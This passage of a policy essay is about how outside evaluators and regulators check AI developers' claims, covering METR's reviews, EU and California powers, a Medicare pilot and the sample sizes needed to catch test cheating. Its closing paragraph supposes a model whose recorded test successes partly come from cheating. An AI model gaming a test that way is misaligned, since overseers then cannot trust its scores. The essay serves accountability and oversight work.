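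A result can also be accurate but not support the claim someone bases on it. OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing several models or testing safeguards, because each purpose needs a different set-up. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the token budget for a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. The smaller budget might be adequate for a fair comparison of two models, but the result would understate what a determined attacker could achieve. If a score is still rising at the largest budget tested, OpenAI wants the report to call it a lower bound.

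The guidance is more demanding than most reporting lists, and every item on it seems useful. But OpenAI wrote it for the people who test OpenAI's models, and its recommended contents for a report omit who paid the evaluators, how long they had and whether the developer could change the text. Staufer and colleagues found that outside testers disclosed least about these conditions. The guidance also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is misaligned, one of the questions on which their independence matters most.

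An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still depend on them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to models and free tokens. Developers took part in 12 of the 15 evaluation reports it lists from March 2023 to September 2026. The other three cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download. To evaluate the leading closed models, METR depends on companies that could refuse to work with it next time. This dependence doesn't show that METR softens its findings, but a guaranteed right of access would remove the doubt.

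METR also reviews developers' arguments about risk, which can reveal weaknesses that rerunning a benchmark would miss. METR (2026) examined a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished material. METR then published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended the first review to readers and explained the differences in an appendix.

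Publishing both the draft and the final version of a review lets readers see what outside scrutiny changed. If a developer corrects its report after seeing a critical draft, and the reviewer publishes only the final verdict, readers never learn what was wrong. Registries could do the same by storing each review with the exact version of the report it covers. They would also have to mark the review as out of date when the developer revises the report, because readers could otherwise assume that an old endorsement covers new claims.

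Governments can go further because they don't need a developer's goodwill. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine companies that refuse access. California protects employees who report serious dangers. Their reports may be the only way for outsiders to learn that a company suppressed a test result.

A Medicare pilot shows what official checks can find. Six companies supplied AI systems that help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that this rose to 84% after people reviewed the rest. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not. The companies' own descriptions of their products could hardly have revealed how often reviewers would overrule the AI. Medicare's managers also sent compliance demands to four of the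 six companies in the first three months, which the public learned only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records.

Inspectors need enough samples to find such errors. Suppose 5% of a model's recorded successes on a test came from cheating. An official who received five random successes would have only about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of these cases (1 − 0.95⁵). To have a 95% chance, the official would need 59 successes. The EU code's minimum of five samples is enough to show what a test looks like but far too few to verify its score, so the AI Office would have to use its right to ask for more.
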